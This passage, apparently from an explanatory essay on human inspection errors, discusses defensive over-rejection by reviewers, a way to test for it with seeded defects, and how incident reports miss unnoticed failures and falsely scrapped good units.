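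The evidence for defensive rejection is indirect so far. The mock-juror studies measured how people judge radiologists, not whether radiologists change their verdicts out of fear. On the Bitron line, about a third of the components the first operator rejected had no defect, but the rarity of real defects explains this just as well. Baggage screeners have more reason than most to fear missing a threat, yet they cleared about half of the bare explosives that the system had correctly flagged, although they were working on a simulator where nobody could get hurt.

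A plant could test for the effect by giving reviewers falsely flagged good boards and boards with seeded defects, both before and after it disciplines someone for an escape. If reviewers start to reject more of the good boards without catching more of the defects, they are protecting themselves. Judging reviewers on both error rates over many boards would weaken the incentive to do this, because a single escape would count for little. Even a good reviewer releases a few defective boards, and whether one of them hurts somebody is mostly luck.

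### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports cover only failures that somebody noticed. At North Anna, the leaking cracks were found because workers happened to machine the weld for another purpose. Similar cracks may remain in welds that nobody has machined, so the number of known misses is a poor basis for estimating the miss rate.

Reports also rarely describe the inspections that went well under the same conditions. The analysts at Shearon Harris regarded the noise and distractions as normal, which suggests they had often worked that way before. To find out whether the conditions caused the miss, an investigator would have to compare error rates in noisy and quiet rooms, or after 5 days and after 24 days without a break.

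Complaints about rental charges have a similar gap. Customers who quickly pay a wrong charge to get the discount may never complain, while customers who did cause the damage may complain loudly. Only the company has records of all its claims.

False rejects are the largest omission from factory incident reports. Nobody investigates a good board that a worried reviewer scrapped, and unless someone re-examines the rejects, the log lists it as a defect she caught. Managers who learn only from incidents therefore see the missed defects but not the scrapped good units, and each new report gives them another reason to tell reviewers to reject more.
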